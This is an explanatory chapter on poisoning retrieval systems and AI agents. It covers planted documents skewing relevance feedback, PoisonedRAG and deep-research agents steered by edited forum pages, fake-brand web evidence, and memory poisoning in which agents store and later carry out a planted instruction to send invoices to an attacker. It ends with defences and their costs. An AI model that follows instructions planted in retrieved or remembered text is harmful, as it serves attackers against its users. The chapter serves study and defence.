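The two documents about Chile reached the copper query's feedback set by accident, but someone selling shares in a mine could put a page there on purpose. Pages rank higher when they resemble the query, so anyone who can guess the query can write a page that ranks highly. Filters that remove irrelevant documents may not catch the planted page, because it is on the right subject.

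### One planted document in five

Suppose the feedback set for "copper mine" has five documents. Four are genuine, and each uses "copper" twice, "mine" once and "ore" twice. The fifth promotes an invented company called Oroval, and uses "copper" and "mine" twice each and "Oroval" six times. It scores 4 on the original query and the genuine documents score 3 each, so it ranks first.

With the usual weights of 1 and 0.75, the Rocchio update gives "copper" 2.5, "mine" 1.9, "ore" 1.2 and "Oroval" 0.9, a total of 6.5. The planted document supplies 1.5 of that, or 23 per cent of the new query. Suppose a second promotional page uses "Oroval" five times and never mentions copper or mines. It scored zero on the original query, but because the planted document added "Oroval" to the query, it now scores 4.5, ahead of the geologist's ore report at 3.6.

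The planted document has extra influence because it is long. If the system first divides the weights in the query and in each document by their total, every document in a feedback set of k has the same share of the new query:

share = (β/k) / (α + β) = (0.75/5) / 1.75 = 8.6 per cent

The ore report then stays ahead of the promotional page, 0.72 to 0.45. But the limit applies to each document separately, so an author who plants three of the five documents gets 26 per cent.

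A language model that reads the five documents has no such limit, and may take its whole answer from the planted one.

### Poisoned collections

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from passages retrieved from a collection. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain that a planted text works only if the search retrieves it and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. They added five planted texts per target question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system then gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time, although the simulated attacker could not see the collection or query the retriever or the model.

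Five texts are about 0.0002 per cent of that collection, but they can fill the feedback set of a system that retrieves five passages, so a large collection offers little protection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported manipulating answers with only one planted text per question.

Both attacks target questions chosen in advance. An outsider can't predict the searches of a deep-research agent, which runs many web searches and writes a report from the results. But Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches keep returning the same few pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents running on GPT-4o-mini. For each topic, they added about 13 words promoting an invented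 product or business to the search result for one such page. They changed only the copy that the agents received, so nothing false went online.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports naming the invention, all runs | Reports naming it, runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The success rate of 38 to 51 per cent in the paper's abstract is from the last column. Over all runs, the rate was 22 to 37 per cent. The rate also varied by topic. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in most reports by agents that had retrieved the page, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 30 per cent or fewer.

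After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a medical supplement forum said people were already trying this on them. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions based on posts from such forums, and 46 of the reports (10 per cent) named a compound that does not exist. The researchers did not attack commercial agents because that would have meant publishing false text. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which forum posts led commercial agents to malicious websites.

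Newer models are vulnerable too. In March 2026 a television investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it, and several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled test of the same tactic in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, using 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones promoting fake brands. The number of planted pages was the same in every version of the test, but their content ranged from the claim alone in the simplest to the claim plus ratings, certificates and test reports in the most elaborate.

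The table shows how often, in percent, five of the ten models tested recommended a fake brand after seeing it. "Warned" means the agent's prompt included an instruction to watch for planted content.

| Model | Plain claim | Claim with false support | Plain claim, warned | False support, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
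| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

Each figure comes from at most 120 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The measure is also strict, because calling a fake brand "worth considering" counts as a recommendation. Even so, the warning helped some models a great deal but GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all. The warning also increased token use by about a quarter on average and made the answers slightly less useful.

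The warning also made agents check more. They found new evidence from an independent source in about 17 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent without the warning. Warned agents found such evidence equally often for plain claims and for claims with false support, but they recommended the fake brand in 28.6 per cent of runs with plain claims and 38.6 per cent with false support. False support resembles the problem of shared errors, except that someone has arranged for the sources to agree. It seems to work by making agents less willing to change their minds after checking.

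### Poisoned memories

A poisoned search result usually affects one answer, but if an agent stores what it read, the same text can affect later tasks. For example, an attacker might write in an email that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent that saves this as a preference could follow it for months.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemoryDojo* with 155 task sequences and five memory systems. They planted one instruction in one item the agent read, then let it carry on with ordinary work. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences whose tasks were all of one kind, such as banking. For the last column, another model had revised the planted text over several rounds to suit each memory system.

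| Memory system | Instruction stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Carried out, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

The two systems with the lowest rates tend to lose the instruction at different stages. Mem0 has a model extract facts from each session, which often leaves the instruction out. Graphiti stores nearly everything but retrieves only short statements of how things are related, which often omit it. Neither was designed as a defence, and the revised text got past Mem0 much more often.

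The planted text also multiplied, because an agent that carried out the instruction could save a record of doing so, which later tasks then retrieved. On average across the five systems, such records appeared in 28 per cent of the retrievals that contained planted text, and in 50 per cent with the revised text. An agent may treat several memories of sending invoices to the same address as an established practice.

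The effect is weaker when the memory also holds ordinary conversations. In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of task, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 such conversations. The agent then carried out the planted instruction in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, though, 45 per cent of the sequences still contained at least one task in which the agent carried it out, and a single occurrence may be enough to do harm if the instruction leaks invoices.

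Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents are easier to exploit the more readily they write and retrieve memories. This creates a tradeoff for developers, since an agent that rarely uses its memory gains little from having one.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

Even without an attacker, a model can find its own first-pass answer in a web search if someone has published that answer as an article.

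Druck and Smith, of the search-marketing firm Graphite, simulated this in *RAG Collapse* (2026) with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each round, the model answered a question ten times from web pages, then turned one or more of the answers into articles for the next round. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things or, for advice questions, were paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse.

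In the most realistic version, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search. On 742 questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", the proportion that had collapsed rose from 7 to 74 per cent. Names that were in all ten of the first answers had disappeared by the end about 7 to 10 per cent of the time, so the answers didn't simply settle on the best-supported names.

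No new human writing entered the simulated web, which makes collapse more likely there than on the real web. Collapse also means that the answers are uniform, not necessarily wrong. But the first step is plausible, since an AI-text detector classified 42.7 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as at least partly machine-written.

One article was often enough to start the collapse. When a single article written by the model was added to the original pages, the model cited it 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.4 per cent for other machine-written pages and 7.4 per cent for human-written ones. Among pages that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model still cited its own article 38.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the others. Druck and Smith suggest that models favour their own writing.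 Another possibility is that the article supports more of the new answer than any other page does, because it summarises those pages and answers the exact question asked. Druck and Smith did not test whether a model cites another model's article just as often, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

Answer accuracy may not show that machine-written text is filling the top results. For each of 1,000 questions, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took ten web pages and gradually added 20 machine-written articles based on them. When these articles made up 67 per cent of the pool, they filled about 80 per cent of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed at about 68 per cent with BM25 and rose slightly with a language model as the ranker. The articles contained the right answer more often than the original pages did (67 per cent compared with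 52), so their high ranking was partly justified.

When the added articles contained deliberate errors, they still took 19 per cent of the top ten places under BM25, but almost none of them reached the top ten under the language model. This doesn't show that such a ranker can resist an attacker, because nobody had adapted these articles to rank highly.

### Do search engines favour machine-written text?

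Recycled text would spread even faster if retrievers favored machine-written text. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported that neural retrievers rank a machine-written passage above a human one with the same meaning. The paper suggested that machine text is more focused and so easier to match. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead proposed that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict.

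Two later studies also found a preference for machine-written text but traced it to training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of labelled web searches. On scientific claims, the untrained version scored 27.7 on nDCG@1 for human passages and 22.7 for machine-written versions of them. After training, it scored 24.0 for the human passages and 31.0 for the machine-written ones. Other retrievers without such training favoured human text on one dataset and machine text on another. Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity, measured with the retrievers' own encoders, agreed with relevance little better than chance.

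In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though not always significantly, while the other eight had mixed preferences. Huang and colleagues identified the labels as a possible cause, because passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable and use slightly rarer words than the rest, as does machine-written text. A retriever could therefore learn to reward that style along with the content.

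The evidence that training causes the preference is strong, because both studies trained the same retrievers and saw the preference shift. There is weaker evidence for the role of predictability and word rarity, whose correlations with the retrievers' scores were at most 0.033 across 57.6 million query-document pairs. These two features can therefore be only a small part of what the retrievers learned. Choosing training examples that balance such features reduced the preference, as did removing the matching component from the embeddings. For keyword search, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that earlier work found no consistent preference.

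### Defences and what they cost

Detecting planted text by its style works badly. Zhang and colleagues tested three measures of how natural a passage looks to a language model, and the planted passages looked more natural than the honest forum posts, so a filter for odd text would have removed honest posts rather than planted ones. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a poisoned report was almost the same as a clean one. Having a language model screen every retrieved page would increase model calls by 33 to 61 per cent, and the researchers did not measure how many planted passages it would catch.

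**Recording where text came from** lets a system treat sources differently. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content, their attack became impossible on those sites. Co-STORM's reports then drew on an average of 10.2 pages instead of 12.5, and their quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The score may not reflect what readers lose without first-hand accounts. An attacker who knows which sites are blocked can also publish elsewhere. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes a softer approach, RAGRank, which includes the source's authority in the ranking. An attacker then needs access to a respected site, which is harder to get but not impossible.

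The record has to come from the system that fetched the page, because if a page can supply its own label, an attacker will label it "human". *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that telling a model who wrote its sources changed the quality of its citations by 3 to 18 per cent, and that models can favour sources labelled as human.

**Answering from each document separately** gives the firmest guarantee against planted text. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved passages into groups, had the model answer from each group alone, and combined the answers with methods that limit the influence of any one group. Suppose the model answers from each of ten passages alone and the most common answer wins. Eight passages give the right answer, one gives a wrong answer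 and one gives neither, so the right answer leads by seven votes. Each planted passage can at worst replace a right vote with a wrong one, which cuts the lead by two. The right answer therefore still wins by at least one vote with three planted passages, whatever they contain, but four can make the wrong answer win.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the limit. Xiang and colleagues could prove a useful minimum answer quality only for some questions. The method also needs a model call for each group, and it suits questions that a single passage can answer. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birth year, the two may end up in different groups. When only one honest passage has the answer, the vote can discard it as if it were planted.

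*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the passages in a way that provably limits how far planted ones can shift the result. It also sets a minimum accuracy, because a system could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to answer.

**Limiting the weight of one source** extends the 8.6 per cent limit from documents to the people who wrote them. If the three planted documents out of five all come from one website, the system can count them as one. This takes little work and needs no judgement about the content. An attacker who knows the rule will spread the text over several sites, so it works only to the extent that new, credible-looking sites are expensive to set up. Agreement like the false support in Bi and colleagues' experiment would get past it.

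**Keeping untrusted text out of memory** is the most direct protection for agents. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against planted instructions do not cover poisoned memories. Letting a model choose what to store is not enough, as the revised text showed with Mem0. A stricter rule would allow only the user's own messages to create lasting instructions, much like the list of rules that an agent can keep through compaction. An attacker who can only send emails or edit web pages could not get around this rule even by knowing it, unless the user pasted the attacker's text into a message. The rule must also cover anything the agent writes after reading untrusted text, or a planted instruction could return in the agent's own records. The drawback is that the agent would not remember useful facts from untrusted text, such as a supplier's new address, until the user confirmed them.
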